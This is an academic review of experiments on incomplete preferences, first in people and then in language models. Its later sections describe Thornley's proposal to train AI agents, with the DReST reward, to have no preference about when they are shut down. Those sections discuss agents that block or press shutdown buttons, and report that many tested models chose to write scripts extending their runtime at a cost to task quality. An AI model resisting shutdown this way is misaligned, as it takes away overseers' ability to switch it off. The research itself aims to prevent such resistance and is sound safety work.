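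A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that indecisiveness matters. In the forced group, 70% of the most decisive third were consistent, compared with 47% of the most indecisive third. Nobody in that group could defer, so the difference can't come from indecisive people making fewer choices. In the free group, the figures were 72% and 78%. Forcing a choice therefore seems to cause inconsistency mainly among people who describe themselves as indecisive.

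Costa-Gomes and colleagues also used a version of the Houtman–Maks index to test which of two models came closer to each person's full record, including deferrals. For 81% of the 54 people who deferred, maximally dominant choice (taking an option only if it is best) came closer than utility maximisation. The comparison favours maximally dominant choice, which allows for gaps in preferences, because utility maximisation requires a choice from every menu and so counts each deferral as a mistake. Utility maximisation will therefore be a poor fit for anyone who defers often, whatever their reason.

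The model with gaps fitted 30% of deferrers perfectly, which is more impressive. One of them took headset v from {v, w, y} and z from {z, w, y}, but nothing from {v, z} or {v, w, y, z}. This person behaved as Schelling did with the encyclopedias. Overload probably doesn't explain deferral in general here, because people were no more likely to defer from larger menus.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferring alone does not show that a person's preferences are incomplete. They claim only that many of the people who deferred behaved as if their preferences were.

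### Ticking several options, or none

Participants in the headset experiments could pick only one headset at a time, which hid any indifference. The 138 people in the gift-card experiment described earlier could tick several options but had to tick at least one. They were one half of a larger experiment, which Gerasimou (2021) reports in full in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*.

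The experiment had 282 participants, split equally between a forced group and a free group that could also decline to choose. Gerasimou excluded nine who always ticked every option or always deferred, which left 138 in the forced group and 135 in the free group. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and participants saw them in 50 menus of two to four pairs. Everyone received a pair from one randomly drawn menu and £2.40 in cash. They lost 30p of the cash if they had deferred at that menu, or £1.20 if they finally chose a pair they had not ticked.

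In the free group, 51% of participants deferred at least once, and about 7% of the group's decisions were deferrals. The menus of two pairs show what replaces these deferrals when people must choose.

| Response to a menu of two | Forced group | Free group |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked one | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Ticked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Ticked neither | not allowed | 12.0% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, forcing a choice would have turned about three-quarters of the deferrals into single ticks, which look like strict preferences, and the rest would have looked like indifference. But the groups may have differed slightly, because the free group took part in September 2019 and the forced group in January 2020 and September 2021.

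Deferral became less common as menus grew, from 12% with two options to 7% with three and 4% with four. Choice overload would have made it more common. Gaps in people's preferences can produce this pattern if people have a clear favourite but cannot rank the rest. With one favourite among the six gift-card pairs, a menu has a best option only if it includes that favourite, which is true of a third of the menus of two, half of the menus of three and two-thirds of the menus of four. The screen layout may also have contributed, because the option to decline was always at the bottom of the list and people often had to scroll down to find it.

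Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models. In the first, the person has complete preferences and ticks every best option. In the other two, the person has gaps and either ticks every undominated option, or ticks the best options if there are any and otherwise declines. For each menu, Gerasimou measured the difference between the set of options a person ticked and the set a model predicted:

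difference = 1 − (number of options in both sets ÷ number of options in at least one set)

If the model predicts that someone will tick a and b, ticking only a gives a difference of 1/2, and ticking only c gives a difference of 1. For every possible ranking of the six options, a computer added up these differences over the 50 menus, then kept the ranking with the lowest total. There are 4,683 complete rankings and 209,527 rankings if gaps are allowed, so models with gaps can fit the data much more easily. Gerasimou counted a model as explaining a person well if the total was at most 5 out of a possible 50. None of the simulated random choosers scored below 13, so chance is unlikely to produce such a good fit.

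| Best-fitting model | Forced group | Free group |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Gaps, ticks undominated options | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Gaps, ticks best options or declines | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| None of the three | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

The summary published with the data, Gerasimou (2026), *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combines the groups and classes 33% of participants as utility maximisers and 22% as having incomplete preferences. The share who seem to have incomplete preferences was almost three times as high in the free group, who could decline to choose, as in the forced group (33% compared with 12%).

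Of the 37 people who fitted the model in which people tick their best options or decline to choose, 30 also seemed indifferent between some options. They ticked certain gift-card pairs together and declined to choose between others, as the theory predicts for someone who has both indifference and gaps in their preferences. The distinction between indifference and gaps is less certain for the 23 people who fitted the model in which people tick undominated options, because that model would predict the same ticks if every case of indifference were a gap instead.

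Gerasimou also fitted the models separately to the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Among the people well explained by some model, the same model fit best in both halves and overall for 50 of 77 in the forced group, but for only 15 of 74 in the free group. In the free group, 17 people moved from a model with gaps to utility maximisation, and 8 moved the other way. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned their preferences during the experiment, so their gaps would have been tentative. But the many changes in both directions may instead mean that 25 decisions are too few to classify a person who can tick several options or none.

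### Asking people directly

Nielsen and Rigotti avoided both the fee and the second chance to choose. Each of the 639 people in their main sample made 50 online comparisons between gambles whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could say they did not know how they ranked two gambles, and those answers were not used in the estimate that determined their pay.

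The 39% who said at least once that they did not know gave this answer 3.3 times on average, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. The share of people is an unreliable measure because it grows with the number of questions. If everyone chose this answer by accident in 1% of comparisons, about 39% of people would use it at least once in 50 comparisons. But those people would give it only 1.3 times on average, so accidents cannot account for most of the answers.

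People also seemed to distinguish not knowing from being indifferent. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two exactly the same and under 1% said they did not know. Another group of 200 people saw some comparisons that hid part of the prizes or described them with needlessly complicated sums, and 76% said they did not know in at least one of these. Missing information differs from conflicting tastes, but the result suggests that people in the main sample were not just reluctant to say they did not know.

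Nielsen and Rigotti also consider a much broader measure of incomplete preferences. Participants repeated the comparisons without the option of saying they did not know. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble. If each reversal counts as evidence of a gap the person is unaware of, 98% of people have incomplete preferences.

That figure is weak evidence of how common gaps are, because someone who states about 45 strict preferences and reverses 14% of them at random is almost certain to reverse at least one. The reversals were concentrated in the comparisons that other people said they could not make, which is consistent with hidden gaps. But people with complete preferences who sometimes misjudge gambles of nearly equal value would also reverse some comparisons more than others. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their data cannot rule out randomness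 in people's choices.

### How far the method shapes the answer

The three methods give fairly similar shares of people who ever decline to choose, but very different rates of declining.

| Experiment | People who ever declined | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions among those who ever declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets, free group | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| Gift cards, free group | 51% | 7% | 15% |
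| Gambles, direct question | 39% | 3% | 7% |

Some of the variation probably comes from differences in the options used. Costa-Gomes and colleagues chose headsets that were hard to compare, while the gambles had only two possible prizes each. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reported gaps mostly between gambles with very different prizes, and indifference between gambles that were more alike. This suggests that gaps would be more common among options that differ in many ways, such as jobs or flats.

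How to interpret a deferral also depends on what happens afterwards. Deferring in the headset and gift-card experiments gave people a second chance to choose, which is attractive to anyone who might change their mind. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, saying "I don't know" brought no such benefit, but it required people to notice that they had no ranking. The headset rate may therefore overstate how often people had no ranking, and the rate for gambles may understate it. For their lottery experiment, Feldman and Zhou planned that anyone who deferred a choice that counted for payment would have to accept some random mixture of the two options. That would remove the benefit of waiting but make deferral attractive to people who like to randomise.

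Results vary even more across the other experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review. In two studies from the 1980s, about 10% of people showed indecision when saying "I do not know" meant that the experimenter chose for them. In a more recent study, 87% of people said at least once that they were unsure, but they still had to name the point at which they would switch from one option to the other. When people could randomise between options, 50–75% did so in a way that might indicate gaps in their preferences.

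Randomising is probably the least reliable of these measures. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the main explanations for why people mix options. It found that random variation in choice was the main cause and that incomplete preferences accounted for only a small proportion of cases.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a substantial minority of people cannot rank some pairs of even simple options, but that each of them can rank most pairs. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably reflect people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments like theirs. We have less reason to trust forced choices between headsets, because people who deferred at least once did so almost half the time.

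## Language models offered a way to decline, or a default

Researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some let a model abstain, and others give it a default and record how often it keeps it. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may abstain or keep the default at different rates.

### Noticing that a ranking leaves a question open

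A model that acts for someone needs to notice when that person's stated preferences don't settle a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), using GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models people's rankings and asked where an item ranked, which of two items a person preferred, or how many people preferred one item to another. When the rankings left the answer open, the only response counted as correct was that the answer couldn't be determined.

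The clearest results come from bundles of items. Suppose a woman has ranked 50 items. A bundle of her 1st and 4th choices is better than a bundle of her 2nd and 5th, because each item in it beats a matching item in the other. But her ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer her 1st and 40th choices to her 2nd and 3rd. The models were right in 85–100% of cases where the ranking determined her preference. Where it didn't, they answered that her preference was undetermined in only 0–20% of cases, and otherwise almost always picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when that item was alone and the other bundle held 20. Letting the models write and run code did not help, because their programs also assumed that the bundle with the highest-ranked item was better.

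These questions test whether a model recognises a gap in what it has been told about someone else's preferences. A model could do well or badly on them whether or not its own preferences are complete. Even the woman in the example may know which bundle she wants. But if a model often overlooks comparisons that the information leaves open, its readiness to choose in other experiments is weak evidence that its own preferences are complete.

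A model doesn't always need to abstain when a client's preferences are only partly specified. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) notes that an acceptable action can still be available. If the same flat comes out best however the missing preferences are filled in, the model can book it without asking.

### Dilemmas with a neutral answer

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about their own priorities. The models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and chose between actions in detailed moral dilemmas that set the same values against each other. In one version they had to choose one of the two options, and in another they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

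When offered neutral answers, the models chose them in 48–100% of the abstract comparisons. In the dilemmas, Llama models usually still picked a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did.

Allowing neutral answers also changed the preferences that Mahajan and colleagues measured. They ranked each model's values once from the abstract comparisons and once from the dilemmas, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 meant the same order and 0 meant no relation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, agreement rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers. When the dilemmas allowed them too, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. The rankings left out neutral answers, so they then depended on the few cases in which a model still chose a side.

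Neither neutral answer describes a preference gap. "Equal preference" describes indifference, and someone with complete preferences should answer "depends" when a question omits the relevant facts. The question "Truthfulness or privacy?" omits nearly all of them. "Depends" suggests a gap more strongly in the detailed dilemmas, but even there a model's choice may depend on something the story leaves out.

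In an earlier experiment, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) described two patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants, and let models choose one or flip a coin. Models hardly ever flipped the coin, and did so much less often than people. For most models, replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

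The human answers are also an imperfect measure of gaps in people's rankings. People chose the coin at roughly similar rates across the 14 pairs of patients, although in nine of the pairs the patients differed in only one respect. Some people may have chosen it because they thought a lottery was fair, even if they had a complete ranking of the patients.

### Staying with what is already happening

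There is little evidence on status quo bias itself in language models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, measured it in three models together with anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates. Cues meant to trigger these biases moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These averages combine all four biases, so the effect of status quo bias can't be separated out from them.

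Omission bias, a preference for not acting, is easier to isolate. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 pairs of dilemmas, and the two versions in each pair have opposite defaults. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will do so unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

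Bewley's rule predicts this pair of answers for an agent that cannot rank the two outcomes. Eight models chose inaction in both versions of 6% to 55% of pairs, depending on the model, and five further models did so in 6% to 25%. In these dilemmas, a model reached opposite verdicts when told to reason from different moral philosophies. The eight models averaged 30% on them, compared with 12% on a random sample of the other dilemmas. Preference gaps would produce that difference, since conflicting values make outcomes harder to rank, but so would close calls.

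A weakness of the design is that inaction is always the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "no" to hard questions would get the same score without any bias toward defaults. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. The table shows averages for the eight models.

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
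| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking might close a tentative gap, which would explain the second row. It is harder to explain why imagining the reverse case would open gaps in more than a quarter of the dilemmas, so some of this inaction probably comes from how the prompt makes the model reach an answer.

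Defaults have a larger effect on agents that operate a screen. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 agents, built on six models, shop at a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the shop preselected one product in each pair and varied which one, so agents would have kept the default half the time if it had no influence. They kept it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high. Overall, preselection multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 8.7.

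An agent with a firm preference would choose the same option whichever one was the default, so it would go against the default half the time. With reasoning off, the agents went against the default in only 8% of choices, so firm preferences can account for at most about 16% of choices.

The agents may still have been indifferent, since their instructions said only that the user was planning a meal with friends. They may also have taken the preselection as a recommendation. A note that a product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category had an even larger effect, raising that product's share of choices to 96–98%. This is consistent with agents that had little preference of their own and followed whatever hint the page offered. How often agents kept the default also depended on the model. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept it 48% of the time, down from 84%, while Claude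 Haiku 4.5 kept essentially every default.

Agents can also favor their own earlier choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, collected 245 web searches whose results were clearly irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again. Almost all models did about 15–30% better when the results appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed the model making the search itself. Sautua's participants likewise kept a gamble more often when they had picked it themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency "inertia bias", but an agent following Bewley's rule would not show it, because such an agent leaves its current course when something else is clearly better. They also trained a small model to judge such results, and its performance changed little with whose search it was.

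### Other explanations for the same answers

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal can look like a deferral. Huang and colleagues found that models often refused to answer ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. Such a model might decline to compare two kidney patients because of the topic, even if it could rank them.

Training can also make models indecisive. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 decisions by people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. None of the models flipped before training, but they often did afterwards. More than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the prompts did not identify which of the 132 people the model was predicting. Still, the result shows that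 training can make a model abstain much more often without matching its abstentions to the right cases.

Trained behaviour can still be a real preference or a real gap in preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) describes training a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, which its later choices matched closely. Some researchers use a training reward called DReST to try to create gaps. Whether trained behaviour is a real preference or gap depends on whether it follows a consistent pattern across menus.

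Explicitly offering models the option to abstain can be enough to make them abstain. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' tasks, models read statements that one item is better than another and had to work out whether a chain of these statements connected two given items. With 150 statements and no list of possible answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always right when a chain existed and always wrong when none did. Adding the answer "not enough information to decide" made it almost perfect when no chain existed, but cut its accuracy to 33% when one did. A test using only pairs without a chain would have made it look as if the model had learned to recognise them.

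The order of the options also affects what models choose. In Huang and colleagues' study, models chose the first answer to opinion questions 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. If an experimenter always lists the default first, this bias will look like inertia. Halimeh and colleagues randomised the positions of the products, so the bias can't explain their result. Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models reliably rejected an investment with a worse return and more risk, but that moving an option or adding a clearly inferior third one could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. Their "completeness" score measures how likely a model is to answer with one of the labels on the menu, such as A or B. An indecisive model could score perfectly in a forced choice, so the score does not test for gaps in a model's preferences.

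Models may also keep defaults because they imitate people. Halimeh and colleagues based their shop on an experiment with human shoppers, and the agents responded to the default more strongly than the people had. Exact imitation would not explain the stronger response, but Dickerson and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to exaggerate what most people do. A model could therefore reproduce inertia that people show because of preference gaps, loss aversion or laziness, and nobody could tell from its choices in a familiar kind of shop which of these was the original cause.

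Errors can lead a model to decline a choice or keep the default. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B often declared two items incomparable because they stopped looking for a chain between them too early. In Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, the larger Llama 3.1 model chose inaction both times in 11% of pairs, and the smaller one did so in 49%. Better reasoning in the larger model explains this difference more easily than fewer gaps in its preferences.

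### Menus that would separate the explanations

Gerasimou's theory of deferral suggests most of the controls for abstention. Suppose a model can donate to charity A, donate to charity B, or decline. A+ is a slightly larger donation to A, and C is a charity the model ranks far above both A and B. The table shows what each explanation for declining predicts.

| Menu | Gap between A and B | Indifference | Refuses to judge charities | Declines too readily |
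|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes A | takes A | declines | sometimes declines |
| A, A+ | takes A+ | takes A+ | declines | sometimes declines |
| A, B | declines | takes either | declines | sometimes declines |
| A+, B | declines | takes A+ | declines | sometimes declines |
| A, B, C | takes C | takes C | declines | sometimes declines |

The test in the first row would identify a model that declines even a single option, as some of Costa-Gomes and colleagues' participants did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall to 33% is a failure on the equivalent of the second row, where one answer is clearly right. None of the experiments on models described here compares the third and fourth rows, which use a small improvement to distinguish a gap from indifference.

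Experimenters should also offer separate answers for "equally good", "I can't rank them", "I need more information" and "I won't answer this". Charging for a deferral, as in the experiments on people, is less useful because a fee that exists only in a prompt may not affect a model's choices.

In tests of defaults, the experimenter should start the model from each option in turn. Keeping the default should take as many clicks as switching, and the question should sometimes be worded so that "yes" keeps the default. As with people, the experimenter should also say that the default was picked at random, and offer both small and large bonuses for switching to test for indifference and habit. To test for imitation, the experimenter could use invented products that no human shopper has written about.

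An experimenter can start a new conversation with a model for every menu, so a model without memory between conversations sees each one afresh, whereas Gerasimou's participants may have learned their preferences partway through the experiment. If a model's internal workings are public, researchers can also read the probability of each answer directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. Researchers could then raise the donation to A step by step and watch the probability of declining. If there is a gap, this probability should stay high over a range of improvements and then fall, but if the model is indifferent, there should be no such range. Because a model's answers are partly random, it would be hard to tell exactly where the range begins and ends, or to distinguish a very narrow gap from indifference.

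## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

Any preference gaps the models in those experiments had were accidental, but Thornley and several collaborators try to create such gaps deliberately. They train agents to have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, hoping the agents won't resist when people switch them off.

### Why indifference is too fragile

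The argument for gaps begins with a theorem in Thornley's *The shutdown problem*. The theorem concerns an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Thorstad sets out the theorem's six assumptions. Five require the agent to be consistent, for example by having transitive preferences and planning by predicting its own later choices. The other is that the agent cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

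Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button isn't pressed will make a press less likely, and one that prefers the outcome it expects after a press will make a press more likely. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes can be relied on to do neither.

If an agent's preferences are complete, having no preference about when it is shut down means being exactly indifferent, and any change in its prospects would end that indifference. If Thornley's fact-finding agent learned that a long run would yield one more fact than expected, it would have a reason to block the shutdown button, and if it learned that the run would yield one fewer, it would have a reason to press the button itself. Engineers would have to restore the agent's indifference after every such change.

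A preference gap survives such changes, so Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown, and its trajectory-length is how long that life lasts. POST has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

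A fact-finding agent that satisfied POST would prefer five facts to four in a long run, but would have no preference between the runs in any of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. Its gaps in preference are also wider than ordinary ones. A £300 discount might settle the renter's choice of flat, but no number of extra facts would make this agent prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

Thornley offers POST as a fallback in case developers fail to make agents that want what people want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. POST may be easier to instil than either because it is simpler. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on human wishes, because an agent that stays on by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that stays on by satisfying its user is not. The length of a run is much easier to check.

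### From POST to Neutrality

POST covers choices between outcomes that are certain, but a deployed agent is never certain when it will be shut down. Resisting shutdown might give it a 1% chance of being shut down at the next step and a 99% chance at the step after, while allowing shutdown might reverse those probabilities.

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down won't necessarily choose at random whether to resist. Resisting and not resisting can each lead to either trajectory length, so POST alone doesn't determine what the agent does. Thornley argues that this will always be true of competent agents, because an agent that gave some shutdown time a probability of zero could never revise that probability, and would bet against that shutdown time at any odds.

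Neutrality is a condition on these choices under uncertainty. Suppose two lotteries, X and Y, can lead to the same trajectory-lengths. If a neutral agent likes what X gives it at least as much as what Y gives it at every length, and likes it more at one or more lengths, the agent always chooses X, even if Y makes a long trajectory much more likely.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) derive Neutrality from POST in two stages. They first show that the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless exactly the same trajectory-lengths are possible under both. When the lotteries have no length in common, this requires assuming only that an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

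The proof is less obvious when the lengths partly overlap. Suppose the agent wants to make money and has a preference between at least some such lotteries. Thornley and colleagues argue that it should then prefer any such lottery that gives a better result than another in nearly all circumstances and a worse result in none. The table shows six plans whose results depend on which of three equally likely cases occurs. To keep the table small, we count two of the three cases as "nearly all".

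| Plan | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short run | $3, short run | $3, short run |
| B | $2, short run | $2, short run | $5, long run |
| C | $1, short run | $4, long run | $4, long run |
| D | $3, long run | $3, long run | $3, long run |
| E | $5, short run | $2, long run | $2, long run |
| F | $4, short run | $4, short run | $1, long run |

Plan A is better than plan B in cases 1 and 2, and the agent has no preference in case 3 because the lengths differ. So it prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which forms a cycle. An agent whose preferences never form a cycle must therefore have no preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap.

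The second stage relies on the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes prefers not to pay to make one of them likelier. For example, a customer might let a wheel pick her ice cream on Monday, although she could have named a flavour. If she bribes the server to tilt the wheel on Tuesday, when everyone has to use it, she is paying for something she could have had for free the day before.

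Each lottery can be divided into its short runs and its long runs. Because the agent has no preference between the two parts, it won't accept worse results in both to make the long runs more likely, a property called Neutrality.

Resisting shutdown usually takes time and effort that the agent could have spent on its goals, so it makes the results worse at every trajectory-length, and a neutral agent won't do it. But an agent that wants only paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. It might also take a successful escape as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley expects resistance in such cases either to be accidental or to take little effort and be easy to notice, and suggests having several separate ways to shut an agent down.

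### A reward for varying the length of runs

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the most profitable trajectory-length and choosing it every time. Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which shrinks when the agent repeats itself. The agent goes through the same environment many times and cannot remember its earlier runs. On run number i, its reward is

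λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is what the agent earns on the task, and m is the most it could have earned in a run of that length. The variable a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments.

Suppose there are two lengths, the agent always earns the maximum, and it has chosen the long run every time so far.

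| Run | Reward for another long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

An agent that chooses the long run four times earns 3.70 in total, while one that alternates between long and short earns 4.11. But an agent without memory can't alternate, because it has no record of which length it chose last. The best it can do is toss a fair coin on every run, which earns 4.01 on average. The advantage of tossing a coin over always choosing the same length grows with the number of runs. Over 32 runs, tossing a coin earns 32.7 and always choosing the same length earns 15.9. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that earns the most under DReST chooses evenly between lengths and earns the maximum within each.

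Dividing by m keeps the agent from favoring long runs merely because they offer more to collect. Developers may not know m for complicated tasks, but a rough estimate seems to be enough. In one test, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's. The agents still mixed short and long runs to a fair degree.

### Whether random choice reveals a gap

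Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and has no preference if it would sometimes choose each. Economists have mostly studied other signs of indecisiveness, such as keeping the status quo or deferring the choice. An agent that follows Bewley's rule keeps its status quo every time, so by Thornley's definition it prefers whichever option it starts with. Thornley objects to relying on a status quo because some menus have no obvious one. The agent also can't defer a choice between run lengths, because every run has to end at some point.

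Indifferent agents may also choose randomly, so Thornley and colleagues test for indifference with small improvements, as in the case of the renter. In one simulated environment, agents always chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another, agents chose randomly between long and short runs that each had a coin worth 1. A single agent that did all this could not be indifferent between the long and short runs, because it would then value both long runs equally and have no reason to always choose the better one. But Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each environment, so no agent showed the whole pattern.

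Hedging is harder to rule out. In the 2019 version of their urn experiment, Cettolin and Riedl treat a liking for randomisation as a rival explanation to preference gaps. The cautious shopkeeper, for example, has a complete ranking but still randomises, even after a small improvement to one option. He judges each option by its worst case, so the rain bet and the mirror bet are each worth −£0.80 to him. If he has to take one, he can toss a coin, which is worth £1 on average whatever the chance of rain. If someone adds a sure 50p to the rain bet, a fair coin is still his best choice, and now guarantees him £1.25 on average.

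An agent in DReST training may choose at random because it ranks whole series of runs by their total reward and is hedging against repeating itself. Since that ranking is complete, the random choices are not evidence of a gap by the stricter standard of Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill.

Thornley could accept this, since "preference" in this work is only shorthand for what the agent does, and the aim is an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. But then random choice matters mainly as a step towards Neutrality. An agent that varies the lengths it chooses only because variety earned it rewards might still give up reward to delay its shutdown, so researchers also need to test whether it does.

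### Results in simulated grids

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated grids where an agent moves about collecting coins. A run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that delays shutdown. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choices between lengths,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The usefulness score is the share of available coins that the agent collects, counting only coins it could have reached in a run of the length it chose.

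Thornley and colleagues trained very simple agents, each in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many gridworlds, and tested them on 200 new ones.

| Agents | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
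| Simple agents, same gridworld | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

DReST made the neural networks more useful in new gridworlds, where they were better at collecting coins within a run than networks given ordinary training. Ordinary training did better in the familiar gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random between run lengths kept the DReST agents from memorising the training gridworlds too closely.

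### Language models that can pay for more time

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues also reported a neutrality score of 0.96 for one language model. Their early language-model results were partly due to the order in which the prompts listed the options, so in October they replaced those results with experiments on four larger models. In these experiments, the options appeared in random order and the models reasoned briefly before answering.

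Each training prompt described a task and let the model choose when to shut down and how good its work would be. In one, the model was analysing a dataset for an economist. It could shut down after 50,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps, with one scoring 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose randomly between the analyses scoring 5 and 9, and never choose those scoring 3 or 7. For comparison, Cullen and colleagues trained other copies of each model on the same 2,048 prompts with an ordinary reward proportional to the score.

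The table shows neutrality scores on 500 new prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

These scores come from eight answers to each prompt. With so few answers, even a fair coin would score only about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b was close to the maximum. The usefulness scores of all four models stayed at 0.99 or higher. Most of the randomness remained when the order of the options was fixed, so the order was not the main source of the random choices this time.

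These results also partly fill the gap in the earlier evidence against indifference. The long run's advantage varied between prompts. For example, it was 9 against 5 in one and 6 against 3 in another. If a single model chooses randomly in both cases, but always takes the better piece of work when the lengths are equal, a complete and transitive ranking by score and length cannot easily explain its choices.

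Cullen and colleagues tested for Neutrality with another 500 prompts, in which the models could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. In one, a model summarising a legal case could spend time writing a script that would probably keep it running for longer, but doing so would make the summary worse.

| Choice | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
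|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

Writing the script lowers the model's score by two points no matter when it shuts down. The expected score still rises from 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50, because the long run becomes much more likely. A model that maximises its expected score should therefore write the script, while a neutral one should not.

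After noticing that DReST had more effect when there was less to gain from paying, Cullen and colleagues added 300 prompts in which paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models paid.

| Model | Main test: before training | Main test: ordinary reward | Main test: DReST | Low-gain test: before training | Low-gain test: ordinary reward | Low-gain test: DReST |
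|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 62.1% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

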